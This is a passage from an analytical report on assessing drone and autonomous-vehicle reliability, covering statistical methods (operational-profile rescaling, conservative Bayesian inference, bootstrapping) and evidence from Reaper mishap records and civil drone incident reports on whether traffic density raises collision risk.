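Bishop adjusts the bound for a new operational profile by comparing how often each segment of code runs under the old and new profiles. A fault in code that runs 100 times as often can cause up to 100 times as many failures. The analyst divides each segment's new execution rate by its old one, averages these ratios, weighting each by the segment's length, and multiplies the bound by the result.

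Suppose avoidance code makes up a tenth of a drone's program and runs only during encounters. When the drone moves from one encounter per 1,000 hours to one per 10 hours, this code runs 100 times as often and the rest runs as before. The average ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, so the bound becomes about 11 times worse. This is correct if faults are equally likely in every line, but the factor is 100 if they are all in the avoidance code.

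Bishop can also give a bound for any profile if the analyst knows the most times each segment could run in one test and uses those maximum rates as the new ones. This fails for programs with no such limit, and Bishop had to abandon it for an antenna-design program that could call itself indefinitely. Code that never ran in testing would make the factor infinite, because its calculation would divide by zero, so Bishop assigns that code a small rate of 1/(*eT*) instead.

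Bishop tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. If the program was tested mostly on mid-range sensor readings and then received mostly extreme ones in use, the bound on its failure rate worsened 346-fold. The worst possible mix of readings would worsen it 1,059-fold. If the test readings were spread evenly instead, the same extreme readings worsened the bound only 1.2-fold, and no mix worsened it more than 6.6-fold. The failure rates of 12 known faults stayed within the rescaled bounds. Mid-range readings rarely trigger the code that checks for extreme values, just as an empty sky rarely triggers collision-avoidance code. Bishop therefore recommends extra tests of the code that runs least.

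The method assumes that code which runs equally often is equally likely to fail. This is a serious problem for a drone that finds obstacles with a neural network, because the network does nearly the same calculation on every camera frame, whether the frame shows empty sky or a crane. Its code would run about as often over the suburb as over the ranch, so the rescaling factor would be close to 1, however badly the network handles cranes.

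### Conservative Bayesian inference

In a Bayesian analysis, assessors start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update these probabilities as test results come in. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and assessors can seldom justify a complete set of them. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. They then use the least favourable result from all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

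Suppose that engineers are 90% confident that their drone meets its design goal of failing in at most one encounter in 10,000. They want to be 95% confident that it fails in at most one in 100. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the drone only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it fails slightly more often than one in 100. Each encounter without a failure makes the second possibility about 1% less likely relative to the first. The engineers reach 95% confidence after 76 such encounters, compared with about 300 under the rule of three. If they had started with only 10% confidence in the goal, they would have needed 517.

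Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars, where each trial is a mile driven and the totals run to hundreds of millions of miles. They also show that no amount of driving without failures can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the starting belief includes no reason to expect better than that goal.

With only three clean encounters, the engineers' confidence would rise from 90% to 90.3%, so nearly all of it would still come from what they believed at the start. Doubt about that belief can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. Strigini (2025) describes a system that its designers believe fails once in 10 million missions. If there is a 10% chance they are wrong and the real figure is one in 100, the overall chance of failure is about one in 1,000.

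Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves to a new city. The car has already driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as an average human driver there. The number of clean miles it needs in City B depends on how confident assessors are that B is no more dangerous than A:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
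|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A, where it started from zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessors began with a strong belief that the car met its design goal in City A, but for City B they have only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse there.

Extra clean miles in City A help only up to a point, after which each one raises the number of clean miles the car needs in City B. The assessors had left open a small chance that City B is harder, and an extremely long clean record in City A makes it more plausible that City A is exceptionally easy. This reasoning derives the worry about the ranch from probability theory.

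If assessors are at most 10% confident that City B is no worse, the method guarantees no confidence in the claim about City B. An operator moving from a ranch to a suburb would struggle to justify even 10% confidence that the suburb is no worse, at least for collisions. The operator could still begin a new assessment in the suburb, starting from what they believe about the drone's design.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. The share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Even with this favourable change, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter replace only about 120 in summer. For a move from summer to winter, or from light traffic to heavy, assessors would lack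 the confidence that the new conditions are no worse, which the method relies on.

### Growing by steps

One reply to the pessimists is that nobody has to prove a system safe for its whole life before first using it. Strigini and Povyakalo supplied the mathematics in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) used it to explain how aircraft certification works, and described operators as "bootstrapping" their way forward.

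The argument begins with evidence from the design process, such as reviews and proofs, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If that is true, it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. So the chance of surviving *n* trials is:

chance of no fault + (chance of a fault × chance that faulty software survives *n* trials)

The first term stays the same as *n* grows. The second shrinks, but more slowly after test flights without failures, because they make the worst faults unlikely. An airliner type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its life. The tests are far too few to justify confidence in all the later flights, but they may be enough for a small number of aircraft over the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they justify another six with a larger fleet.

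Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast an operator can expand. If engineers are 92% sure that the system has no dangerous fault, and they want 95% confidence that no mishap will occur, each period without a mishap justifies about five times as much further operation. A fleet of constant size can run for ten more months after two clean ones. If vehicles join at a steady rate, the fleet accumulates operation faster, so a clean year justifies only about another year and a half.

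In one example, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period it can be confident about to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year of expansion, that period never falls below about 15 months.

This is a good answer to Butler and Finelli because it replaces an untestable claim with a series of smaller ones. But it requires high confidence in the design at the outset, which Bishop and colleagues think is plausible for a simple safety system in a mine or factory, but not for a car on public roads. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a possible way to get that confidence, by pairing complex software with a backup simple enough that it might be perfect. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the backup has a flaw, the two together fail at most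 about once in a million demands, plus any failures with a common cause. In the chapter's example, common causes add ten times that one-in-a-million risk.

### When each step is also busier

Bishop and colleagues require future demands to come from the same mix as past ones. They warn against using a record from summer to make predictions about winter. Suppose the operator of the drone with 3,000 clean hours ignores this and uses the factor of five to justify 15,000 hours in the busy place. The drone has met 3 aircraft so far and will meet about 1,500 there, so the operator is expanding by a factor of 500. The same least-favourable calculation then gives 92.1% confidence of no failure, so the 3,000 hours have added almost nothing to the 92% that the engineers started with.

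The operator can fix part of this by counting encounters and increasing density gradually. In the table below, each stage lasts 3,000 hours and is ten times as busy as the one before. The last column shows how often a second aircraft arrives during an encounter, assuming encounters last a minute and aircraft arrive independently.

| Time between encounters | Encounters in the stage | Encounters with two aircraft at once |
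|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3 | 0.00005 |
| 100 hours | 30 | 0.005 |
| 10 hours | 300 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 50 |

Each new stage has nine or ten times as many encounters as all the earlier stages combined. By Bishop and colleagues' figures, the engineers then need to start out about 93% sure of the design instead of 92%. So higher density alone does not invalidate the argument, as long as the encounters remain similar.

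Encounters with two aircraft at once increase with the square of traffic density, so they rarely occur in the first three stages but happen about 50 times in the fourth. A drone that avoids any single aircraft perfectly but always fails when a second one appears would have about a 60% chance of reaching the fourth stage without a failure, but almost no chance of completing it without one.

The design evidence may not apply in a new environment either. A drone's inability to detect cranes is not a dangerous fault in a place without cranes. Engineers who were 92% sure of the design may have been right about the ranch, but they need to reconsider that figure before each move. If they also update the software between stages, they have to show that the update did no harm before counting the earlier record.

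Evidence builds up much faster in busy places. Thirty hours with an encounter every 10 hours provide as many trials as 3,000 hours in the quiet place. A short, closely watched period in heavier traffic can therefore provide more evidence about collision avoidance than years over the ranch. But it also exposes real aircraft to a drone whose record can't rule out that it would fail to avoid 63% of those it meets.

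## Military mishap records

The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone, has flown millions of hours, so its record should escape some of these limits. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from the ground, often by satellite from another continent. According to the Air Force Safety Center, Air Force Reapers had flown 2,673,310 hours by 30 September 2021 and had 62 Class A mishaps, or 2.32 per 100,000 hours. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.0.

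The total number of Reaper mishaps is a good measure of how often the aircraft were seriously damaged in the places the Air Force flew them. But the total doesn't separate failures that depend on the density of the environment from those that don't, and it omits some kinds of accident.

### What the count leaves out

The published rate covers only mishaps in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* lists ground mishaps separately, as "non-rate producing". In September 2023, a Reaper's spinning propeller killed a test engineer during a ground test, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The accident depended on density because it required a person within reach of the propeller, but as a ground mishap it would not raise the rate.

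The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups, and Groups 1 to 3 cover those weighing up to 1,320 pounds. Losing one of these drones does not by itself count as a Class A mishap, though a death or enough damage to something else would. The rule therefore excludes the loss of most drones that fly low, among helicopters. StrategyPage's *UAV Aerial Collisions* (2011) reports that bystanders in combat zones saw passing aircraft, usually helicopters, knock down Ravens, which weigh about four pounds. Raven operators suspected that such collisions also explained many unexplained losses, but very few collisions were recorded.

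The Army counts its own mishaps, so its drones don't appear in the Air Force's figures. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) notes that those figures also exclude losses an enemy causes directly. The damage needed for a mishap to count as Class A on cost alone rose from $2 million in 2017 to $2.5 million by 2021. A destroyed Reaper counts under either threshold, but some damaged ones would count only under the older one.

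The Class A mishap rate for all Air Force drones was 3.8 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. It was 3.58 in 2016. Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022) reported a rate of 1.96 for 2021, and the rate then rose to 2.91 in 2023. Crewed aircraft had rates of 0.94 in 2021 and 1.18 in 2023. If drones flew about 300,000 hours a year, their increase from 2021 to 2023 amounts to three extra mishaps, which could easily be chance.

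Air & Space Forces Magazine's totals for later years show a bad 2024, then the fewest Air Force Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and an even lower rate in 2026 up to late May. These totals combine crewed and unmanned aircraft, so drones may or may not have followed the same trend. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted 12 Reapers lost to accidents in Air Force reports from 2021 to April 2026. That count is probably too low, because the Air Force lost six in fiscal 2023 alone and can take a year to publish a report. The public first learned in August 2026 of a Reaper lost in August 2025.

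### A clean start that meant little

The Reaper had no Class A mishaps in its first 3,461 flight hours, then ten in the next 48,933, a rate of about 20 per 100,000 hours. At that later rate, the first 3,461 hours would produce 0.7 mishaps on average, with a 49% chance of none. By the rule of three, a clean record over those hours rules out only rates above 87 per 100,000. The Air Force therefore had too few hours to judge the mishap rate, and the clean start is not evidence that a low-density environment hid the drone's weaknesses.

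Jaussi and Hoffmann calculated the Reaper's cumulative rate at several points up to 1,139,063 hours. Combining their figures with the later total gives an approximate rate for each stretch:

| Reaper flight hours | Class A mishaps | Per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First 3,461 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 48,933 | 10 | 20.4 |
| From there to 506,250 | about 11 | 2.4 |
| 506,250 to 1,139,063 | about 19 | 3.0 |
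| 1,139,063 to 2,673,310 | about 22 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement came early, and the rate then stayed roughly level for about a million hours, partly because of a faulty generator. From about 2013 to 2016, at least seven Reapers crashed after their generators failed in flight, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). If all seven crashes fell in the fourth row of the table, the rate there would have been about 1.9 without them. The Air Force added an alternator that could temporarily supply power after a generator failed, and bought newer Reapers with a backup generator. In fiscal 2017, generators no longer appeared in the short descriptions of Reaper mishaps, and the drone had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours.

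The Air Force found the generator's latent failure mode through long use. The failure could bring down a Reaper without involving another aircraft.

### Crewed aircraft improved in much the same way

Critics of military drones used to compare them with crewed aircraft that had been in service for decades. One such comparison, for the five years to 2005, gave 14.2 losses per 100,000 hours for the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, against 1.6 for the A-10 attack jet. But the Predator had flown only about 140,000 hours in total by then, and the A-10 more than four million. Jaussi and Hoffmann instead compared the Reaper with six crewed types at the same number of flight hours. The table gives some of their results, as cumulative Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours:

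| Total hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

The Reaper's rate fell much as the others did. Jaussi and Hoffmann found a statistically significant difference only from the F-16, which did worse.

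Their test is weak, as they partly acknowledge. They applied a chi-square test, which is meant for counts, to cumulative rates, and each of these rates includes all the mishaps behind the previous one. Failing to find a difference this way doesn't show that two aircraft are equally safe. Another weakness is that the F-16, F-15 and A-10 passed a million hours in the 1980s, when Air Force flying was generally more dangerous. The F-22 fighter is a fairer comparison because it reached 100,000 hours within about a year of the Reaper. At 100,000 hours, the Reaper's rate was nearly double the F-22's, but chance could explain the gap, since there were only about 12 mishaps against 6.

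Seven aircraft with different missions all ended the comparison with a lower cumulative mishap rate than they had at 100,000 hours, although the rates of the F-16, B-1 and F-22 rose at first. Engineers fix faults in new aircraft and crews learn to operate them, so one would expect a drone's total mishap rate to fall in either empty or crowded airspace.

### What brought the drones down

The Washington Post reviewed 50,000 pages of accident investigations and found 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014) lists the main causes as mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. Drones hit homes, farms and highways, but the Post found only one mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft, about 0.24% of the crashes.

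Many official one-line descriptions list a lost link, a failure of the radio or satellite connection between the crew and the drone. Colonel William Culver, who led the Air Force's aviation safety division, told Air Force Times that this label often misleads. Many parts of a drone can cut the link when they fail, and the summary then records the lost link instead of the broken part. Sorting mishaps by cause from these summaries would therefore overcount communication failures and undercount electrical ones. This error matters little for the question of density, because both kinds of failure can happen with no other aircraft nearby.

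Human error is harder to sort. The share of mishaps attributed to people varies widely across the studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann reviewed, partly because the studies define the category differently. One found human factors in 79% of a set of mainly Predator mishaps from 1993 to 2003, while another found human error in 42% of 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2004 to 2012. Researchers in this tradition classify errors by the kind of mental slip, such as poor skill, a bad decision or a misperception. Misjudging the distance to another aircraft and misjudging the height of a runway would both count as misperception, although only the first requires other traffic.

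Individual accident reports are therefore more useful than the percentages. In June 2016 a Reaper crashed on a test and training range in Nevada about two minutes after one crew handed it over to another. It was flying at 8,500 feet, and the new crew did not realise that the lowest altitude set in the autopilot was 9,000. When they engaged that setting, the drone began to climb. The pilot took the climb for a malfunction and used a command that switched off the autopilot and its stall protection. The pilot then reduced power and went back to the handover checklist with the nose still too high. The drone slowed until it stalled, then spiralled into the ground. The pilot had missed the stall warnings and, sitting in a control station, could not feel the aircraft slow down.

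A Predator crashed near Kandahar in March 2013 after a lightning strike damaged its electronics. The crew had agreed to stay up to half an hour longer despite an approaching storm because a nearby base expected an attack. In 2024, a Reaper's propeller came off over the Mediterranean. *US destroyed a lost Predator drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes an August 2025 loss in which a damaged wire shut off a Reaper's fuel. The crew glided it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing that buckled the landing gear.

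All four accidents could have happened with no other aircraft in the sky. The same seems true of the six Reapers the Air Force lost in fiscal 2023, whose problems ranged from engine and electrical failures to loss of control, according to Air Force Times. If it is true of nearly all 62 Class A mishaps, then at most a few of the mishaps behind the Reaper's rate of 2.32 per 100,000 hours depended on traffic density.

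### The Shadow and the C-130

The one drone that hit a crewed aircraft was an Army RQ-7 Shadow. On 15 August 2011 it collided with an Air Force C-130, a four-engined transport, over eastern Afghanistan. The unarmed Shadow was on a surveillance flight and weighed 350 pounds, roughly 1/440 as much as a loaded C-130.

The Shadow drone struck the C-130's left wing between the two engines, tore open the front of the wing, bent some of the spars inside and damaged a propeller. The crew shut down one engine and made an emergency landing at a forward base. Nobody was hurt, and the Shadow was a total loss. An Air Force spokesman called the damage to the C-130 "light", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A witness quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's What It Looks Like When a Drone Crashes Into a C-130* described a "massive hole" that had broken the fuel tank, and wondered whether the aircraft would ever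 fly again.

Army officers blamed the transport's crew for the collision, although early coverage had suggested that the drone was at fault. Breaking Defense reported that the drone "struck" the transport and that the accident had revived doubts about letting drones into American airspace. In the officers' account, relayed by sUAS News' *C130 and RQ 7 collision, fingers pointing at C130 crew*, air traffic control had told the Shadow to circle off the end of a runway, and the C-130 "flew right through" the holding pattern. Colonel Robert Sova, who managed drone capabilities at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said the transport's crew had not followed procedure and were not where they thought they were.

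Readers of the site, at least one of whom claimed to have flown in Afghanistan, were unconvinced. One asked why anyone would have an aircraft circle off the end of a runway. Another said that drones there were usually not where controllers said they were. A third explained that this Shadow was guarding the base's perimeter and so had to stay close to it.

The investigators' full report was apparently never published, but sUAS News' *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* later printed what it said was their finding. According to the extract, the Shadow was 4,500 feet above the ground when the C-130 overtook it "on a procedural deviance". The investigators also blamed airspace management, citing poor oversight and the controller's experience. This largely supports the Army, but the only evidence is one short extract from an unnamed source.

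Whoever was at fault, the collision required two failures, as in the gas model. The C-130's crew failed to avoid the Shadow, and the Shadow's operators had no good way to notice an aircraft approaching from behind. The operators would have had the same limitation on every earlier flight, but it did no harm until another aircraft flew through the same air. The location also fits the Australian pattern, in which most collisions happened in or near an airport circuit.

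Two months later the Army and Air Force agreed on new procedures to keep their aircraft apart, according to StrategyPage's *UAVs Saved By The Third Dimension* (2011). The Army was also developing a system that would use existing ground radars to warn drone operators of nearby traffic. Army officials were certain it would have prevented this collision. That is plausible, but the system was still in testing, and a warning helps only if the operator has time to act on it.

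The Air Force's drone figures omit this collision. The Shadow belonged to the Army and was too small for its loss alone to be a Class A mishap. If the damage to the C-130 was costly enough to count, it would be recorded as a mishap to a crewed aircraft.

### Other collisions, and attacks

On 18 August 2020 two US drones fell burning over Idlib in north-western Syria. A defense official said they had collided, but could not confirm their type or whether gunfire had played a part (Altman, 2020, *Two US drones collide and crash over Idlib, Syria, defense official says*). The War Zone's *Two MQ-9 Reaper Drones Collide Over Syria After Days Of Sightings* (2020) identified them as Reapers. Opposition groups said they had shot both down. Scramble's *Crash two MQ-9 Reapers in Syria* (2020) says they probably belonged to an agency such as the CIA, because regular coalition operations did not use the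 airspace over Idlib.

Reports that two drones collided over Idlib are too uncertain to add a collision to the Air Force's record. If the drones did collide, the accident would show that average traffic density can understate the risk of collision. Few aircraft flew over Idlib, but two drones working together can come dangerously close in an otherwise empty sky, so density has to be measured around the drone itself.

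Hostile acts don't belong in the comparison. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck a Reaper's propeller over the Black Sea, PBS reported, citing American officials. That July another Russian aircraft dropped flares from a few metres above a Reaper over Syria and badly damaged its propeller, according to Air Forces Central's *Russian unprofessional behavior over Syria* (2023). In both cases a pilot flew close on purpose, so the number of aircraft in the area is a poor guide to the risk. The same is true of the 23 or more Reapers that Task & Purpose counts as shot down over Iran and Yemen.

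A far worse collision, between an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet, both crewed, killed 67 people over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (Toropin and Kessler, 2025) reports that investigators found a broken altimeter in the helicopter, problems with the pilot's night-vision goggles, and earlier warnings about helicopters near the airport that the FAA had not addressed. Over an empty training range, the same altimeter fault might have gone unnoticed.

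### How many collisions to expect

The accident reports and studies above describe no confirmed accidental collision between an Air Force Reaper and another aircraft. If there were none in the Reaper's 2,673,310 flight hours, whether that is surprising depends on the expected collision rate.

The Danish estimate of one collision per million hours was for small drones at low altitude, so applying it to Reapers is only an illustration. If that rate held for every Reaper hour, collisions were independent, and the Air Force recorded each one, the expected number would be 2.7 and the chance of none would be *e* to the power −2.7, or about 7%.

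Other rates give quite different answers:

| Assumed rate | Expected collisions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| One per ten million hours | 0.27 | 77% |
| One per 1.3 million hours (Australian light aircraft, 1991–2003) | 2.1 | 13% |
| One per million hours (small drone over Denmark) | 2.7 | 7% |
| One per 100,000 hours (on a busy US airway, nobody avoiding) | 27 | Practically zero |

A record with no collisions would therefore rule out only the last rate at the usual 95% level. Reapers can't have spent all their time on busy airways with no one taking steps to avoid collisions. Perhaps they flew in emptier air, or commanders kept other traffic away, or controllers and other pilots did the avoiding. The Reaper itself is less likely to have done much of it, since Task & Purpose lists detect and avoid among the upgrades on a newer version, the MQ-9B. A clean collision record would mostly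 reflect the drone's surroundings and the people managing them.

### What a proper test would need

Business Insider's *Military Drone Crashes Are On The Rise* summarises a Washington Post finding that drone accidents in the United States jumped as the military brought drones home and flew them more often in airspace shared with civilian planes. This increase alone does not show that low-density environments hide failures, because it is in the number of crashes rather than the crash rate, and more flight hours at home would raise that number even in empty airspace. The Post also attributed the crashes to pilot errors and mechanical failures, most of which could probably have happened with no other aircraft nearby. Its count of 49 crashes since 2001 was incomplete because the military did not release all its records.

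A proper test would begin with flight hours. Analysts would use radar and position signals to work out how much other traffic was near the drone in each hour, at its own height. Other investigators, who did not know those densities, would decide whether each mishap needed another object nearby. For each type of failure, the analysts could then fit

expected mishaps = hours × base rate × density^*b*

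where *b* measures how strongly density matters. If *b* is 0, density makes no difference, as one would expect for engine failures. If *b* is 1, doubling the density doubles the mishaps per hour, as the gas model predicts for collisions when avoidance stays the same. The hypothesis would fail if *b* were close to 0 for collisions and near misses. Engine failures would again serve as the control group.

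Analysts should also compare quiet and busy hours within the same year and version of the aircraft, because a large fall in the total mishap rate can hide a rise in collisions. The Reaper's mishap rate fell from 20 per 100,000 hours in its early years to 1.4 in the period after 1.1 million hours. Suppose that over the same time the Air Force moved its Reapers into busier air, and their collision rate rose tenfold, from one per ten million hours to one per million. That would add less than 0.1 to the total rate, too little to notice against the fall.

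Crew experience needs the same treatment. The Air Force bought the Predator as a technology demonstration and rushed it into service, which affected its control stations, manuals and early training. Its first crews were learning on an immature system. The two people flying the Reaper that crashed in August 2025 had flown it almost 60 times in the previous 90 days. If new crews start out over quiet ranges and experienced ones fly over busy war zones, the difference in skill could hide the effect of density.

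War zones can also change how serious an accident looks. After the forced landing in August 2025, American forces removed the Reaper's sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site. If it had landed in South Dakota, where its crew was, they could have towed it away and perhaps repaired it. Crews in a war also take risks for people on the ground, as the Predator crew did near Kandahar when they kept their aircraft in the path of the storm.

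Even with all this information, there would be too few collisions to show whether density matters. If Reapers spent half their hours in quiet air and half in air ten times as busy, and density had no effect, each collision would be equally likely to fall in either half. Three collisions would all fall in the busy half by chance one time in eight. Five would all do so less than one time in twenty, but four would not be enough to reach that threshold. At one collision per million hours, the Air Force would need about five million hours to expect five, nearly twice what the Reaper had flown by 2021.

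The published records don't have enough detail for even a rough version of this test. They give hours by year and aircraft type but not by place, and they don't describe nearby traffic. The report on the August 2025 loss did not name the country where the drone came down. The records can show that Reapers became more reliable and that most of the serious mishaps with a known cause could have happened with no other aircraft nearby, but not whether the risk of collision rises with traffic density, or by how much.

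The Air Force could do better with data it probably already has, such as its flight logs and radar tracks. It could count near misses instead of collisions, since the gas model predicts hundreds of passes within 500 feet for every collision. At that rate, the near misses recovered from radar for a single year of Reaper flying might be enough to estimate *b*.

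## Civil drone records and delivery-drone crashes

Military records give a drone's flight hours but not its surroundings. Civil reports may mention the power line, stadium or bean field where a drone came down, but they hardly ever record how many other drones flew safely past similar places. Whether anyone files a report also depends on how many people are nearby, so population density can seem to affect crash rates when it doesn't.

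### Which crashes get reported

US rules for small drones give a pilot ten days to tell the FAA about a flight that seriously injured someone, made anyone lose consciousness, or damaged property other than the drone, according to eCFR's *Safety event reporting*. A crash in a pasture that destroys only the drone therefore needs no report.

Suppose 100 drones lose power over ranches and another 100 over suburbs. If one drone hits property on the ranches and 40 do in the suburbs, the FAA will receive one report from the ranches and 40 from the suburbs. Engine failures are supposed to serve as the control group, but in these reports they look 40 times as common in the suburbs.

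Even the reports that pilots do file can be hard to obtain. MuckRock's *Database of sUAS drone accident reports* records Ben Welsh's freedom-of-information request to the FAA for them. British air accident investigators publish short reports on many small-drone crashes, including some that damaged only the drone, so fewer minor crashes should be missing from the public record there.

Voluntary reports have a similar bias, because somebody has to notice the crash. Suppose each witness has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With *w* witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^*w*:

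| Witnesses to each crash | Crashes reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 20 | 64 |
| 100 | 99 |

If a ranch crash has one witness and a suburban crash has twenty, moving a drone to the suburb multiplies its reported crashes by about 13, even if it crashes just as often.

Analysts could try to correct for this by dividing the rise in reported collisions by the rise in reported engine failures. Suppose collisions actually become twenty times as common in the suburb and engine failures don't change. If each witness has a 5% chance of reporting either event, reported collisions rise about 257-fold and reported engine failures 13-fold, and dividing gives the true factor of twenty. But people are probably more likely to report collisions, because someone wants compensation for the damage. If each witness to a collision has a 50% chance of reporting it, reported collisions rise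 only 40-fold. Dividing by the same 13 then gives a factor of about three, so the correction can hide most of the real effect of density.

### What pilots tell NASA

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has had a form for drones since 2021. *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems*, by the system's director, Hooey, counts 692 drone-related reports from April 2021 to June 2024, about 18 a month. Drone operators filed 340 of them, which is less than one for every 1,000 of the some 416,000 remote-pilot certificates the FAA had issued by October 2024.

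Crews of airliners, light aircraft and air taxis filed another 300 reports. These reports can only come from places where crewed aircraft fly, so a drone that strays 300 feet above its permitted height might produce one near an airport but none over the ranch.

Hooey also gives the type of place for 265 reports that NASA had fully processed. Reporters could choose more than one type:

| Where the drone was flying (in, near or over) | Reports |
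|---|---|
| Airport or heliport | 87 |
| Open space or field | 81 |
| Private property | 60 |
| People or populated area | 34 |
| Moving vehicles | 17 |
| Crowds | 10 |

Open fields appear in the reports more than twice as often as populated areas, but nobody knows how many flights took place over either. If pilots flew equally often over open fields and near airports, the two would have about the same number of reports per flight. If they flew ten times as often over open fields, airports would have about eleven times as many reports per flight.

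Open fields can also contain other aircraft. Several agricultural pilots told NASA about near misses with drones while both aircraft were spraying crops. One pilot, who was trying to stay under power lines, swerved to avoid a drone working the next field. A wingtip touched the ground, and the aircraft flew on with "a large amount of corn" on the front of its wing. The pilot had seen nobody near the drone. A county with two aircraft has a very low average density, but that does little to prevent a collision if both are working adjacent fields on the same morning.

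Sun and Hubbard (2025), in *An Examination of UAS Incidents*, used the same NASA database to compare kinds of airspace. They took 150 reports of flights by licensed drone pilots and sorted them by airspace class, the letter that sets how closely controllers manage the traffic:

| Airspace | Reports | Most common problem | Near misses and collisions with crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (busiest airports) | 23 | Airspace violation (18) | 1 |
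| C (medium-sized airports) | 23 | Airspace violation (21) | 0 |
| D (smaller airports with a tower) | 39 | Airspace violation (30) | 4 |
| E (other controlled airspace) | 15 | Airspace violation (14) | 1 |
| G (uncontrolled) | 38 | Equipment trouble (20) | 1 |
| Special use (restricted) | 12 | Airspace violation (12) | 0 |

At first sight, the pilots' reports fit the hypothesis. In uncontrolled (class G) airspace, where there is usually less traffic, pilots mostly reported dead batteries, lost satellite positioning and broken radio links, which led to ten crashes or fly-aways. Only one class G report in 38 involved a near miss, with a crop-duster. In classes B to E, six reports in 100 involved a near miss or collision with a crewed aircraft.

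Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The mix of reports also depends on the rules. Pilots need permission to fly in classes B to E, so there are more ways to break a rule there. Some pilots flew without permission, and others flew above the permitted height, including one who mistook feet for metres. These violations reduce the share of every other kind of event. Some labels are also doubtful. In one case summary, a drone that struck the basket of a flying hot-air balloon is labelled a "near miss". Another case is labelled a collision, although the pilot had only panicked at the sound of an aircraft, climbed too high and landed safely.

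In another of the class G reports, a drone flew off and crashed, probably after losing satellite positioning. The company told its pilots to keep quiet or lose their jobs, and a team went secretly to recover the wreck. NASA learned of the crash because its reporting system is confidential. Such a crash would be much harder to keep secret in a shopping street.

### Measuring how much drones fly

Neither set of NASA reports has a denominator, the number of flights or hours that produced the incidents. *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, supplies part of one. ASSURE placed sensors near US airports to pick up Remote ID, the signal drones use to broadcast their identity and position. The sensors record where drones fly whether or not anything goes wrong.

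Commercial UAV News' *The Report That Might Explain the Delay in Part 108*, which appears to summarise the same study, says that drones often flew within 3,000 feet of heliports, many of which are missing from aeronautical charts. Drones also often flew low over residential neighbourhoods. A drone moved from a ranch to a suburb may therefore encounter many more drones, as well as more helicopters.

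The coverage is incomplete. By mid-April 2025, only about half of the drones registered for licensed pilots complied with Remote ID, and most of the signals the sensors received came from within a mile. These gaps distort comparisons of crash rates if the share of flying that goes unrecorded differs between places. Suppose drones fly 1,000 hours in a suburb and 1,000 over farmland, and drones that broadcast account for 60% of the suburban hours and 40% of the rural ones. The sensors would record 600 hours in the suburb and 400 over the farmland. With one crash in each place, the suburb's crash rate per recorded hour would be a third lower than the farmland's, even though the true rates are equal.

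The sensors were also near airports and other aviation hubs, so combining their data with crash reports would give a crash rate for busy places only. A comparison would also need data from quiet places.

Near misses would be the obvious events to count in the numerator. The usual evidence for one is a pilot's report of seeing a drone from the cockpit. Wallace, Winter and colleagues, who study near mid-air collisions, consider such reports "highly subjective" because the pilot must judge the drone's distance and height by eye. Recorded positions from both aircraft would avoid the need for these estimates, at least for the half of drones that broadcast.

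### Amazon's drone on the test range

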